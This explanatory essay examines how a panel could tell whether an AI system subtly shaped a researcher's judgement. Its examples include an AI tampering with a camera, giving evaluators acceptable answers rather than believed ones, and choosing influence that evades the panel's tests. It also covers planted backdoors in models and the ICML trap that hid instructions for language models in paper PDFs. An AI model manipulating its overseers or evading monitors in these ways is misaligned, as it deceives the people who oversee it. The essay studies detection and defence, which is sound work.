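The person under suspicion may have the most to lose. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026 after investigating a suspected leak to an outside researcher. The case shows how hard it can be to answer a charge about secret information, though it did not involve influence by an AI. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had supposedly mishandled. OpenAI disputes their account, saying that its investigation found violations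 of clear policies and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns.

Some of the researchers had set their chats with the outside researcher to delete automatically. Two of the three say OpenAI's leaders gave this as a reason for firing them, while the company says their use of the messaging app was not the only reason. Neither side can now use the deleted messages to prove its case. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, said colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. If he is right, the firings may also have discouraged the people most likely to report a problem.

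A suspicion of influence would be even harder to answer, because there may be no specific act that the researcher could show she didn't commit. The CIA held the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko for more than three years while its officers argued about whether he was genuine. The researcher would face nothing so harsh, but if she lost her project because of a criterion she had never seen, she couldn't explain that the panel had misread her records.

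Most of the secrecy in her case has to last only until she has answered. The panel can then show her the records and the criterion it applied, and let her reply before anyone makes a decision. She might point out that the access logs don't cover two months when she worked from a copy of the data on another server. Once she has seen the criterion, the panel has to assume that the system may learn it too, and use a different one for the next interview.

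## Evidence that does not rest on the person's answer

The access logs that the panel shows the researcher would exist even if she had refused an interview. So would her conversations with the system, the reports she wrote and the opinions she expressed before she first used it. The panel could also consult colleagues who have never used the system. None of this evidence depends on her honesty or self-knowledge, though all of it can mislead in other ways. Alignment researchers have discussed why anybody should trust an earlier judgement over a later, better-informed one, and that question applies to her opinions from before the six months.

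### An advertisement for paperclips

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, considered how to train an AI to report what it knows about things that people can't see. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. The AI might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would still look fine. If the AI can predict what the camera will show, it must in some sense know about the tampering, and the researchers wanted it to say so when asked. Sending a human inspector would not solve the problem. The researchers treat the inspector as one more sensor, since a capable enough AI could disable the inspector and write the report itself.

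The laboratory's researcher is also a kind of sensor, but the system may have changed her judgement, which is harder to detect than a fake report. An appendix on subtle manipulation describes a case of this kind. Someone watches a ten-second advert by a brilliant marketer whose only aim is to increase the number of paperclips. Five years later he decides that paperclips are great and spends his time making them. He can look back over how he reached this view and find nothing wrong.

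Whether the advert harmed the man depends on who judges it and when. In foresight evaluation, people judge an action before it happens, based on its predicted results. If the man had known what the advert would lead to, he would have refused to watch it. In hindsight evaluation, people judge the action once they are living with its results, and the man now approves. An AI rewarded through hindsight evaluation can therefore gain reward by changing the people who judge it.

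Decoupled evaluation removes this incentive by using judges whom the action has not affected. Foresight evaluation is normally decoupled, because an advert can't have changed the judge's mind before anyone has shown it. For an AI's long-term plans, Christiano and colleagues suggest asking people in one possible future to judge a different one. The AI then couldn't raise a future's score by making the people in it easy to please.

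The panel's interview was a hindsight evaluation. The panel asked the person whether the six months had changed her for the worse, but those months might also have changed the judgment she used to answer.

The obvious weakness of foresight is that the man would not normally know what the advert was going to do to him. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing him with the people he might have become. Suppose he could have watched any of 1,000 adverts and didn't care which. If 999 of his possible future selves would think a life of making paperclips a waste, and only the one who saw the marketer's advert would disagree, he has a reason to distrust that one. He doesn't need to know how the advert works, or even that anyone manipulated him. The method relies on such manipulation being rare unless somebody very carefully selects an action to produce it.

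The comparison needs an AI that can predict what all these people would conclude, so the AI must be roughly as good as the marketer at working out what adverts do. It also has to report its predictions honestly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that developers can't guarantee honest reporting by training an AI only with feedback on its behaviour. Even if the feedback contains no mistakes, the AI may learn to give answers that its evaluators would accept as true, instead of the answers it believes. The proof doesn't show that this is likely.

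### When the earlier judge is wrong

A laboratory could try a crude version of the comparison with real people. Several researchers might analyse the same test results, one without an assistant and the others each using an assistant from a different developer. If only the person who used the system under test favoured fewer checks, the panel would want to know why.

But being the exception would not make that person wrong. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to their own method. People need air of a certain composition to think clearly. If an AI imagined them breathing many other mixtures, most of which slowly drove them mad, the average would favour madness, and sane people breathing ordinary air would look like the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let other arguments override the average, such as the argument that one situation is closest to the conditions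 people are used to.

Earlier judges can also reject real learning. If the panel favored the researcher's first estimate of the failure rate over her later one, it would bring back the double counting that the system helped her correct.

They may also not understand the situation they are judging. On her first day, the researcher might not have known what half the tests measured. Somebody who can't follow a prediction may instead judge it by how satisfied the people in it seem, which is unreliable because the paperclip maker is satisfied too. Their judgement would then rely on hindsight even though they made it in advance.

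*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this disagreement. The usual mathematical model of a decision-maker has one reward function, R(s, a, s′), which scores what happens when an action a turns situation s into situation s′. The paper replaces it with a family of functions, R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′), where θ stands for the preferences a person has at the time. The same event can get a high score under one θ and a low score under another, and the AI's actions can change which θ the person has. The paper argues that existing alignment methods may reward questionable influence when people's preferences can change like this.

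Christiano and colleagues propose handling unfamiliar futures in small steps. Each person judges only the near future and chooses someone to make the next judgement, usually a slightly later version of themselves. A researcher in March might not understand what she will think in September, but she can probably tell whether she would trust herself in April. Small errors could add up. If each monthly step had a 5% chance of letting a harmful change through, the chance of at least one getting through in six steps would be about 26%. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk and point out that people already take it whenever they make choices that affect what kind of person they will be tomorrow.

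Another reply is that people don't have to predict every result if they can decide in advance which influences to accept. The researcher might agree to accept any correction that she can reproduce from the raw data, and to reject conclusions based on summaries she has not checked. This rule would allow the correction to her script, but not her growing habit of trusting the summaries. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes similar limits, which it calls meta-preferences, for the AI system itself. Among other things, they restrict how far the system may shift a person's preferences or beliefs while it tries to serve them.

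Such a list may be hard to draw up. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, has often pointed out that people's views develop partly through their dealings with others, who may be competing with them and have AI advisers of their own. This can make it difficult to separate the social influences a person wants from manipulation those advisers make possible. The researcher's list would surely include arguments from colleagues she respects, but one of them may be repeating what the system told him.

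A rule against manipulation also needs a definition that people can apply. A commenter on the essay *decoupling deliberation from competition* argues that a sane civilisation would already have many people working on such definitions, but that almost nobody is.

### Writing the baseline down

The laboratory can consult the researcher's earlier judgement only if somebody recorded it. A good record would include her estimate of the failure rate, her reasons for it, the kinds of failure she considers serious and the results that would persuade her to drop a check. A note that she was "cautious about AI" would be of little use. She could also decide a set of invented cases on her first day and a similar set six months later.

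Suppose she wrote at the start that she would count every failure and drop a check if fewer than 2% of tests failed. Six months later she reports a rate of 1.8%, but she has stopped counting failures that the system corrected within a minute. The panel can apply her original rule to the new results. If that gives a rate of 2.2%, her advice depends on the change to the rule, and the panel can ask an engineer who hasn't heard her argument whether the change makes sense. The change may well be an improvement, because a failure that lasts for seconds may do no harm.

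The panel has learned where to look but not why she changed the rule, because a change over six months can have causes other than the system.

An unchanged view doesn't rule out influence either. The test results might have made her more cautious if the system had not kept explaining them away. In that case, her answers would be the same in both months because the system had kept her from changing her mind.

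A baseline can also come too late. Someone who used an earlier version of the system, or learned the subject from AI-written material, was already exposed when she recorded her views. President Lee's statement to his Cabinet had this weakness. In the researcher's case nobody asked for a baseline, so the panel has to search her old emails and reports. These may not contain the estimates it needs, but she wrote them before anyone questioned her judgement.

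### Colleagues who have not used the system

The panel could also give the raw test results to an engineer who has never worked with the system and ask him which checks he would keep. This comes close to the test for harmful influence, which is whether a competent outsider would accept her reasons. If he reaches her conclusion, her managers have a reason to accept it that doesn't depend on her state of mind. If he disagrees, the system may have misled her, or she may have learned something in six months that he can't see in the data.

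He should start with the results rather than her memo, which may repeat the system's arguments and omissions. If he has to ask her what the results mean, his verdict will depend partly on her judgment.

It may be hard to find someone who has not been exposed to AI. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where more than 17,000 researchers reviewed papers. The conference banned some reviewers from using language models (LLMs) at all and allowed others to use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to evaluate the work. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a model anyway.

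Other workplaces have the same problem. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 respondents in which about half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules, and more than half reported concealing their use. An engineer who says he has not used the system may therefore be hiding that he has, so the panel would again be relying on somebody's word.

The person may also have read the AI's output without realising it. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar studied how people react to messages when nobody tells them whether an AI was involved. According to PsyPost, readers assumed a person had written the messages and formed good impressions of the senders.

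People who really avoid AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Before ICML assigned the policies, 16% of reviewers said they preferred the ban. Some survey respondents who had not used a model said they distrusted its judgement, or that only people should review papers. If the panel picked such a person to assess an AI system, he might recommend more checks because of an opinion he held before he saw the results.

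Colleagues who use the same system are much easier to find, but they are not independent judges. If five engineers each ask it to list the ways a test could fail, and it leaves out the same one every time, all five are likely to overlook it. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than five separate opinions would be, just as repeated interviews add less evidence when their errors are correlated. Kim and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI assistance can make people's ideas and work more alike.

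Separate opinions can lose some of their value if an AI combines them. At ICML, area chairs oversaw the reviewers and recommended decisions on papers. Of the 72 area chairs who described in the survey how they had used language models, 46% had used one to combine different reviewers' views. If the laboratory's managers asked the system to summarise five independent reports about itself, a slant in the summary could affect how they understood all five.

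### What a transcript can establish

Transcripts show what the researcher asked, what the system replied and when, including details she can't remember. If the panel compares the system's summaries with the raw results, it may find that the summaries consistently omitted one type of failure. The panel would then know that she had received misleading information, even if neither she nor the developers had noticed.

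The order of events can rule out some explanations, as with President Lee's earlier statement. If she proposed dropping a check in March and the system first mentioned the idea in April, she did not get it from the April conversation.

But a transcript does not show how a reply affected her. She may have skimmed it, disbelieved it or forgotten it. A complete recording of the paperclip advert would be ten seconds long and might look like any other advert. A viewer might need to understand people about as well as the marketer did to predict its effect.

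Copied text is not much more revealing. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people use a chatbot to write opinion pieces about remote work, and scored how much of each piece matched one of the chatbot's replies word for word. The average score was above 0.95, where 1 means an exact copy. But somebody who pasted in the chatbot's first draft would get the same score as somebody who spent ten minutes revising it with the chatbot first. Tabach also asked each participant for one piece in favour of remote work and one against, so copying an argument was no sign of believing it.

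Records are also often incomplete. Several respondents to the ICML survey suggested that conferences give reviewers an approved model that logs its use. The logs would record what reviewers did with that model, but not what they did with another one on their phones. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which workers preferred a commercial AI tool to the ones their employer had approved. A researcher who knows that the panel will read her transcripts might put her most awkward questions to a different model.

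Reading the transcripts creates a problem too, because anyone who reads all six months is exposed to whatever may have persuaded her. The laboratory could give each month's transcripts to a different reader, but then nobody would be well placed to notice a gradual change.

### Many documents and one document

Without a transcript, the panel might look for signs of AI in the researcher's reports. Statistical methods can estimate how common AI writing is in a large collection without identifying the documents that contain it. They work because language models use some words more often than people do.

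Suppose a word appears in one of every 1,000 reviews that people write and in 11 of every 1,000 that a model writes. If it appears in two of every 1,000 reviews in a large collection, the model wrote about 10% of the collection, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. But a single review containing the word has only a 55% chance of being from the model, and nearly all of the model's reviews don't contain it. Real methods use many words, which makes them more precise, but estimating a share is still easier than classifying one document. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate of this kind, by Liang and others, that language models may have substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at several computer-science conferences.

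Mistakes about individual documents matter more, because somebody may lose a job over them. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, note that existing detectors can't reliably distinguish a review that a model wrote from one that a model only polished. Kim and colleagues report that five detectors, tested on 50,156 reviews, often classified polished human reviews as AI-written. At a large conference, even a low error rate would lead to hundreds of false accusations. The difference between writing and polishing matters a great deal to the panel, because a researcher who lets the system correct her grammar has given up much less than one who lets it choose her conclusions.

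Human readers may not do much better. In the second part of Tabach's experiment, 251 judges saw pairs of the opinion pieces and had to pick the one a human had written. In fact, both writers had used the chatbot, but one had seen a warning that detection software would scan the text. The judges picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time, although the two groups had copied about equally from the chatbot. This evidence is weak because the nearly 2,000 choices covered only 41 texts, but it suggests that a text can seem slightly more human even if its author didn't rely less on AI.

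### Hidden marks at a conference

The organisers of ICML 2026 avoided guessing from writing style. They set a trap for reviewers who had agreed not to use language models, and described it in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). No reviewer who had insisted on the permissive policy was under the ban. The trap, which was based on the method of Rao and colleagues, worked like this:

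1. The organisers made a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF file, which a person reading the page would not see, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. If a reviewer gave the file to a model and pasted its answer into the review form, both phrases would usually appear in the review.
4. Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer was merely pointing out the hidden instruction.

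The chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both phrases by accident. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a one in 10,000 probability that the method would wrongly flag at least one review under the ban.

The conference flagged 795 reviews by 506 people and deleted those reviews. It also removed the 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged. Of the 506 people, 398 were reviewing because they had submitted papers of their own, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2% of all submissions.

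The method was much worse at clearing people. In tests before the conference, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but only if they received the file. A reviewer could also delete the phrases or get around the instruction, and its existence was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues said the method might catch only some of the most careless cases. Kim and colleagues' other measures suggest it missed many.

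| Evidence of AI use among reviewers under the ban | Result |
|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | About 1.5% of reviews |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers who answered |
| Pangram, a program that classifies text | About 48% of sampled reviews partly or wholly AI-written |

These figures are not directly comparable. The survey counted people instead of reviews, left out reviewers the conference had caught, and relied on volunteers. Pangram makes mistakes, and may have flagged reviews that a model had only polished. But the permissive policy provides another check. Under that policy, 91.5% of the reviewers who answered said they had used a model, while the hidden phrases turned up in only 2.9% of reviews.

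At ICML, a flag was nearly conclusive evidence of AI use, but the absence of one was very weak evidence that no model was used. If 22.5% of the reviews under the ban involved a model and every flag was correct, a review without the phrases would still have about a 21% chance of involving a model. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), which applies the same idea to students' homework, likewise does not treat a missing mark as proof of honest work, because a student can retype the question by hand.

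### Using an AI without changing one's mind

Agarwal and colleagues said they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. The reviewers had broken a promise, but some may have reached the same verdict on the paper that they would have reached alone.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the policies affected verdicts in general and found almost no difference. Among the papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under that policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

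A second comparison covered 940 papers that had reviews from both kinds of reviewer. The organisers had randomly assigned a policy to people willing to accept either. The average scores differed by only 0.002 points.

These results compare two policies, not reviewing with and without AI, because many people ignored the ban. In the second comparison, Pangram classified 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written and 35% under the permissive policy, a gap of only 13 percentage points. The margin of error allows average scores to differ by about 0.07 points in either direction. If the policy changed AI use in only 13% of reviews, an average score shift of about half a point in those reviews would fit the data. If the gap in use was nearer to the survey's 69 percentage points, the largest score shift that would fit is about 0.1 points.

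Harsher and kinder verdicts could also have cancelled out, leaving an average near zero. One reviewer wrote in the survey that they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", and the experiment can't show whether that reviewer was right. Still, it shows that the panel can't assume, just because a person used an AI, that she would have reached different conclusions without it.

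The laboratory's researcher has never hidden her use of the system, so the panel would learn nothing new from finding a secret mark in her reports. A mistake copied from the system would be more useful evidence. Suppose the system's summaries gave the wrong cause for a group of failures, and her report gives the same wrong cause although the raw logs have the right one. She could have made the same mistake herself, but she more likely took it from the summaries. A correct finding in both the summaries and her report would be much weaker evidence, because she could have got it from the logs. Once the panel has found a copied mistake, it can correct the mistake and see whether her case for fewer checks still holds.

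## Whether any test could be conclusive

Suppose the panel puts everything it can observe about the researcher into one file, including her answers, the recording of her interview, the access logs, the transcripts, her old emails and another engineer's analysis of the same tests. Statisticians can set a limit on how well any reader, including some future program, could tell from this file whether the system had made her advice less reliable, whatever method the reader used.

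### Files that both groups produce

In a hypothetical case, many researchers have all recommended fewer checks. Harmful influence led some of them to that view, and the others reached it without any. The invented figures below group their files by whether each researcher kept opening the raw logs and whether each kept to the failure-counting rule they wrote down at the start.

| What the file shows | Influenced researchers | Uninfluenced researchers |
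|---|---|---|
| Kept opening the logs, kept the rule | 35% | 50% |
| Kept opening the logs, changed the rule | 25% | 30% |
| Stopped opening the logs, kept the rule | 20% | 15% |
| Stopped opening the logs, changed the rule | 20% | 5% |

Any test of these files is a choice of which kinds to flag. If the panel flags only researchers who stopped opening the logs and also changed the rule, it detects 20% of the influenced group and wrongly flags 5% of the others, a gap of 15 percentage points. If it flags everyone who stopped opening the logs, it detects 40% and wrongly flags 20%, a gap of 20 points, which is the largest any such test can achieve. Also flagging people who kept opening the logs but changed the rule would reduce the gap to 15 points, because that kind of file is more common among uninfluenced researchers.

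Statisticians call this largest possible gap the total variation distance between the two groups. If P(x) is the probability of file x for an influenced person and Q(x) is its probability for an uninfluenced person, the distance is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over every possible file. The distance is 0 if both groups produce every kind of file equally often, and 1 if no kind of file occurs in both. For any test at all,

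detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

At a distance of 0.2, a test that wrongly flags 5% of uninfluenced people can therefore detect at most 25% of influenced people. In the table it detects only 20%, but other pairs of groups at the same distance would allow the full 25%. The limit also holds for real files, which come in far more than four kinds.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains the same limit for programs that judge whether a person or an AI wrote an essay. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible average error rate is ½(1 − TV). When the distance TV is 0.2, this is 40%, against 50% for a coin toss. A better program can get closer to this limit but can't beat it, because the essay doesn't contain the information needed to do so.

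Nobody has measured this distance for people who work with AI systems. It could be much larger than 0.2, and if so, a good test might exist that no one has found.

### Adding to the file

The limit applies to a particular set of observations, so the panel can raise it by observing more. More evidence can't reduce the distance, because a reader can ignore the addition. Schnell contrasts a program that reads a finished essay with an interrogator who can ask another question.

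Research on AI-written text shows how much extra evidence can help. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes a proof that even the best detector barely beats guessing when human and AI writing overlap heavily. But *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if any difference remains, the distance between the two sources approaches its maximum of 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows.

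Suppose an engineer repeats one of the researcher's analyses from the raw data, and the chance that he finds a serious error is 30% if the researcher has been influenced and 10% if not. The distance is then 0.2. If he repeats 20 analyses and the errors are independent, the distance rises to about 0.76. Flagging anyone with at least five serious errors would detect 76% of influenced people and wrongly flag about 4% of the others.

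That would be a very useful test, but it needs 20 independent chances to detect the influence. The system may have affected only one judgement, such as whether a failure that lasts for seconds should count. If she applied that judgement in all 20 analyses, they would all be right or all be wrong, so repeating them would add little, as with repeated interviews whose errors are correlated. An engineer who shared her view of short failures would find no errors.

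### An influencer that anticipates the test

So far we have treated the influenced researchers' files as fixed. But an AI might have several ways to persuade a researcher to run fewer checks, and some would leave fewer traces than others. It could encourage her to stop opening the logs, which the access records would show. Or it could leave her habits unchanged and suggest lists of possible failures that always omit the same one.

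If the system has learned what the panel looks at, perhaps from the verdicts on her colleagues, it can favour influence that doesn't change the panel's evidence. The percentages for influenced researchers in the table might then become 45, 33, 15 and 7, from top to bottom. The distance would fall from 0.2 to 0.05, and a test that wrongly flags 5% of uninfluenced people could detect at most 10% of influenced ones. At a distance of zero, the panel could do no better than choosing people at random.

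The system can't hide every effect of its influence, because the influence is useful only if it changes her advice. Suppose every influenced researcher recommends fewer checks, and so do half of the uninfluenced ones. The distance between the groups is then at least 0.5, however well the system hides the other effects. But this guarantees only a poor test, which flags everyone who recommends fewer checks, including half of the uninfluenced researchers. The test also doesn't help a panel that questions people only after they have made that recommendation.

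To shrink the distance on purpose, an AI would have to predict how each kind of influence would affect a particular person's answers and work months later. It would also have to steer her precisely enough to produce one effect without the other, while she read other things and talked to other people. No AI has been shown to do this. The persuasion experiments suggest a much cruder ability, because the AI persuaded people mostly by making more claims, and information about the individual participant helped it little.

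A weaker version of the problem can arise without such skill. Some influence leaves few traces by accident, as when people's opinions shifted even though they had accepted none of an assistant's suggestions. If developers keep discarding versions of a system because the panel flags their users, they may also end up with one whose influence the panel can't detect. A distance of zero is best treated as a worst case for reasoning about far more capable systems, and there is no evidence that the panel faces it now.

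### Backdoors that no one can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that someone can hide a flaw from every practical test, at least in certain machine-learning models. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The bank tries the program on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get any loan approved by changing a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount.

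One of their methods works on any model and uses digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a computer can check without the key. The altered program looks for a valid signature hidden in the details of each application. If it finds one, it gives the answer the key holder wants. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the unaltered program. Someone who can only submit applications and see the results cannot feasibly find one on which the two programs differ.

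Goldwasser and colleagues hid a backdoor in two simple kinds of neural network, even from someone who can read the entire network and its training data. A dishonest company follows the normal training procedure but secretly picks the numbers that are supposed to be random. To detect the backdoor, an inspector would have to solve mathematical problems that researchers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

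These results depend on that unproven belief about hard problems and apply only to inspectors with limited computing power, whereas the total variation limit applies even to a reader with unlimited computing power. Even if the honest and dishonest networks are quite different, an inspector could have no practical way to detect the difference.

The proofs are about programs that a dishonest company can rewrite directly or train with numbers it has secretly picked. They don't show that a person could give sound answers to every question the panel thinks of and bad advice on one kind of question it never asks, though such a person is easy to imagine. The researcher could already think for herself before she used the system, which supplied only part of what she read and heard for six months. Nobody has shown that a person can carry anything like a cryptographic signature. The loan program's backdoor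 also does nothing until somebody uses the key, while the panel is worried about influence that may already have shaped her advice.

A later result suggests that it matters how a flaw gets in. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can only add training examples, labelled to teach a model which inputs should set off the backdoor. If this works, the model has learned to recognise the trigger from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can use the same training procedure to learn to recognise it too, so the attacker can't teach a trigger that is too hard for this defender to learn.

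Kaneko tested this on four language models. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input. When recognising the trigger required solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

An AI that works on someone through conversation seems closer to Kaneko's attacker than to a company that chooses a network's starting numbers, which is mildly encouraging. But Kaneko's defender has complete access to the model, a supply of labelled triggers and the ability to train again. The panel can't train a second researcher in the same way. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger from detecting that a backdoor exists, and the panel has not moved beyond detection.

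Goldwasser and colleagues suggest trying to neutralise backdoors without finding them. For example, the bank could add small random changes to every application, which might destroy a hidden signal. This works only if the bank has a good idea of how large the signal can be. The laboratory's nearest equivalent is to have someone else redo the researcher's analysis. The decision then depends less on her judgement, whether or not the system has influenced her.

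### The defector who would not confess

The CIA spent years investigating a man it suspected an adversary had prepared to pass its tests. Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, approached the agency in Geneva in 1962. He offered information in return for about $250 in Swiss francs, which he needed to replace KGB money he had spent on drink and women. He said he would never defect, because he didn't want to leave his wife and daughters in Moscow.

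Nosenko came back to Geneva in January 1964, two months after the assassination of President John F. Kennedy. The accused assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, was a former US Marine who had lived in the Soviet Union for two and a half years. Nosenko said he had supervised the KGB's file on Oswald, and that the KGB had found Oswald of no interest. A few days later, Nosenko said that Moscow had ordered him home by telegram and that he had to defect at once.

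The CIA later worked out that nobody had sent such a telegram, and Nosenko admitted inventing it so the agency would accept him. He had also lied twice about his rank and produced an official KGB document to support the second lie. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had warned that the KGB would send someone to discredit him, and much of what Nosenko said contradicted or played down Golitsyn's information. If the KGB had sent Nosenko, the United States could not trust his reassuring story about Oswald.

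In April 1964 the CIA's division for Soviet operations confined him in a house in Maryland and began to interrogate him. In August 1965 it moved him to a specially built jail in the woods. He never confessed. In October 1967 the agency gave the case to its Office of Security, where an officer, Bruce Solie, questioned him in friendly conditions for more than a year and cleared him. Polygraph tests in 1964 and 1966 had suggested he was lying, but one by Solie in 1968 suggested he was telling the truth. An outside examiner who reviewed all three for Congress considered the 1966 test the most reliable.

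The Office of Security later called Nosenko "the most valuable and economical defector this Agency has ever had". Tennent Bagley, the officer who had first handled him, was still arguing in 2013 that the KGB had sent him. In the same year W. Alan Messer, another former CIA officer, proposed that Nosenko was under KGB control in 1962 but defected on his own initiative in 1964, and that the KGB then supported his story because it wanted Americans to believe what he said about Oswald.

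### Five paths to a verdict

In *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment*, published in the CIA's journal in 1987, Richards Heuer used the case to compare five ways of deciding whether a source is part of a deception. Heuer, a former CIA officer known for his work on how analysts make mistakes, came to believe that Nosenko was genuine. He considered all five methods useful but found that each could mislead an analyst who relied on it alone.

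An analyst can begin by asking what the other side would gain. The KGB had plausible reasons to send a false defector, such as discrediting Golitsyn, protecting a spy inside the CIA, or distancing itself from Oswald. But a rival service nearly always has some reason to deceive, so finding one doesn't show that it did. Guesses about motive can also mislead people who want to clear a suspect. MuckRock's *CIA abandoned logic to clear Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko* criticises the agency for assuming that the KGB would send a false defector to disown Oswald only if it had not been behind Kennedy's assassination.

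Much of the case against Nosenko came from anomalies in his story. Peter Deriabin, a defector who had worked in the same parts of the KGB, noticed that Nosenko couldn't describe how the KGB checked its files or how it vetted Soviet citizens before they travelled abroad. Deriabin concluded that Nosenko had probably never been a KGB officer, at least in Moscow. But Nosenko drank heavily and exaggerated his own importance, so his story might have contained anomalies even if nobody had sent him. If the KGB had carefully prepared him as an agent, it would presumably have taught him to describe how it checked its files.

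Heuer's litmus test compares a source with another whose reliability the analyst thinks he knows. Nosenko failed when the doubters at the CIA compared him with Golitsyn, but passed when the FBI relied largely on two Soviet informants of its own. One of them, Alexey Kulak, had confirmed that Nosenko was a lieutenant colonel, but Nosenko later admitted that he was a captain. This suggested to the doubters that Kulak was also part of the deception. The test could be no more reliable than the source used as the standard, and each side had doubts about the other's.

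One test is how much the other side has lost, on the theory that the KGB would not give away valuable secrets just to make an agent believable. A CIA memo of March 1964 described Nosenko's production of intelligence about the Soviet Union as "practically nil". An internal rebuttal, published by The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, says this is incorrect and that nobody had consulted the three people in the CIA's Clandestine Service who had the background to judge. Bagley said that none of the spies Nosenko helped to expose was an active, previously unsuspected agent with access to government secrets, but the Office of Security said that leads from him that the Soviet division had ignored resulted in an arrest and prosecution.

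The last of the five is to work out what each theory predicts and wait to see what happens. The interrogators expected an agent under enough pressure to confess, and Nosenko held out for more than three years. This should have counted in his favour, but they could suppose that the KGB had trained him well. Later witnesses did not settle the matter either. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, said Nosenko was genuine and then went back to the Soviet Union. A retired KGB officer, Sergey Kondrashev, told Bagley the opposite.

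The laboratory's panel could go wrong in the same ways. It might suspect the researcher because the system has a reason to look safe, or because she has misremembered some dates. It might compare her with a colleague who has used the same system. It might predict that an influenced person would break down under questioning, although someone unaware of the influence has nothing to confess.

### What a record can prove

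In 1979 the US House Select Committee on Assassinations said it was "certain" that Nosenko had lied about Oswald, according to MuckRock. It could not say whether he had lied to the FBI and the CIA in 1964, to the committee in 1978, or both times. If two statements contradict each other, at least one must be false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. The finding also did not show that the KGB had sent him. He might have lied to make himself seem important, as he had lied about the telegram to get out of Geneva.

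Schnell shows that evidence can prove one explanation only if it would be impossible under the other. Features of an essay that are unusual for a human writer may make it very likely that an AI wrote it, but they can't prove it. By this standard, a record can prove exposure to an AI, or come so close that the difference doesn't matter. A reviewer whose report contains two phrases from a hidden instruction to language models has almost certainly used a language model. A transcript can prove that the researcher read a particular claim, and an access log can prove that she was wrong about whether she had opened the logs. None of this proves that the system changed her judgement, because nobody can observe what she would have advised without it.

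The total variation limit applies equally to flags and clearances. At a distance of 0.2, a test that never wrongly flags anyone can detect at most 20% of influenced people, and a test that never misses an influenced person can clear at most 20% of uninfluenced ones. In practice the two differ, because exposure tends to leave traces and the absence of influence leaves none of its own. An influenced researcher could have opened the logs every week, answered every question sincerely and passed a polygraph test. To clear someone for certain, the panel would need a record that no influenced person could have produced.

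The panel could have a conclusive record if the person could not have been exposed to the system. Suppose an engineer spent the six months at a polar research station, with no access to the system, its output or anyone who had used it, and sent in his recommendation before he came home. The system could not have influenced him. If he had worked in an ordinary office, the panel would have to rule out every memo, summary and conversation through which the system's output might have reached him, as well as anything he had seen before. For the woman who used the system every day, even a complete and spotless record would not settle the question.

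### Acting without certainty

Someone could accept all this and reply that few important decisions wait for a conclusive test. American police need only probable cause to arrest a suspect. In most civil cases, a claimant must show that her claim is more likely true than not. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is still short of certainty. Courts require more proof when a mistake would do more harm. Doctors who suspect bacterial meningitis usually start antibiotics before a laboratory confirms it, because a delay can kill the patient and an unnecessary dose seldom does much harm.

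Schnell also notes that an imperfect test can be extremely useful. If the distance between two equally common groups is 0.9, the best test is wrong only 5% of the time. A panel would be making a mistake if it refused to act on such evidence because it fell short of proof.

Unlike doctors, who can follow patients and find out how often a test was wrong, the panel may never learn whether it was right about anyone. Courts often never learn the truth about a crime either, and they deal with this partly by deciding in advance who has to prove what. An acquittal means that the prosecution failed to prove its case, not that the defendant is innocent, and the state normally can't try him again on the same charge.

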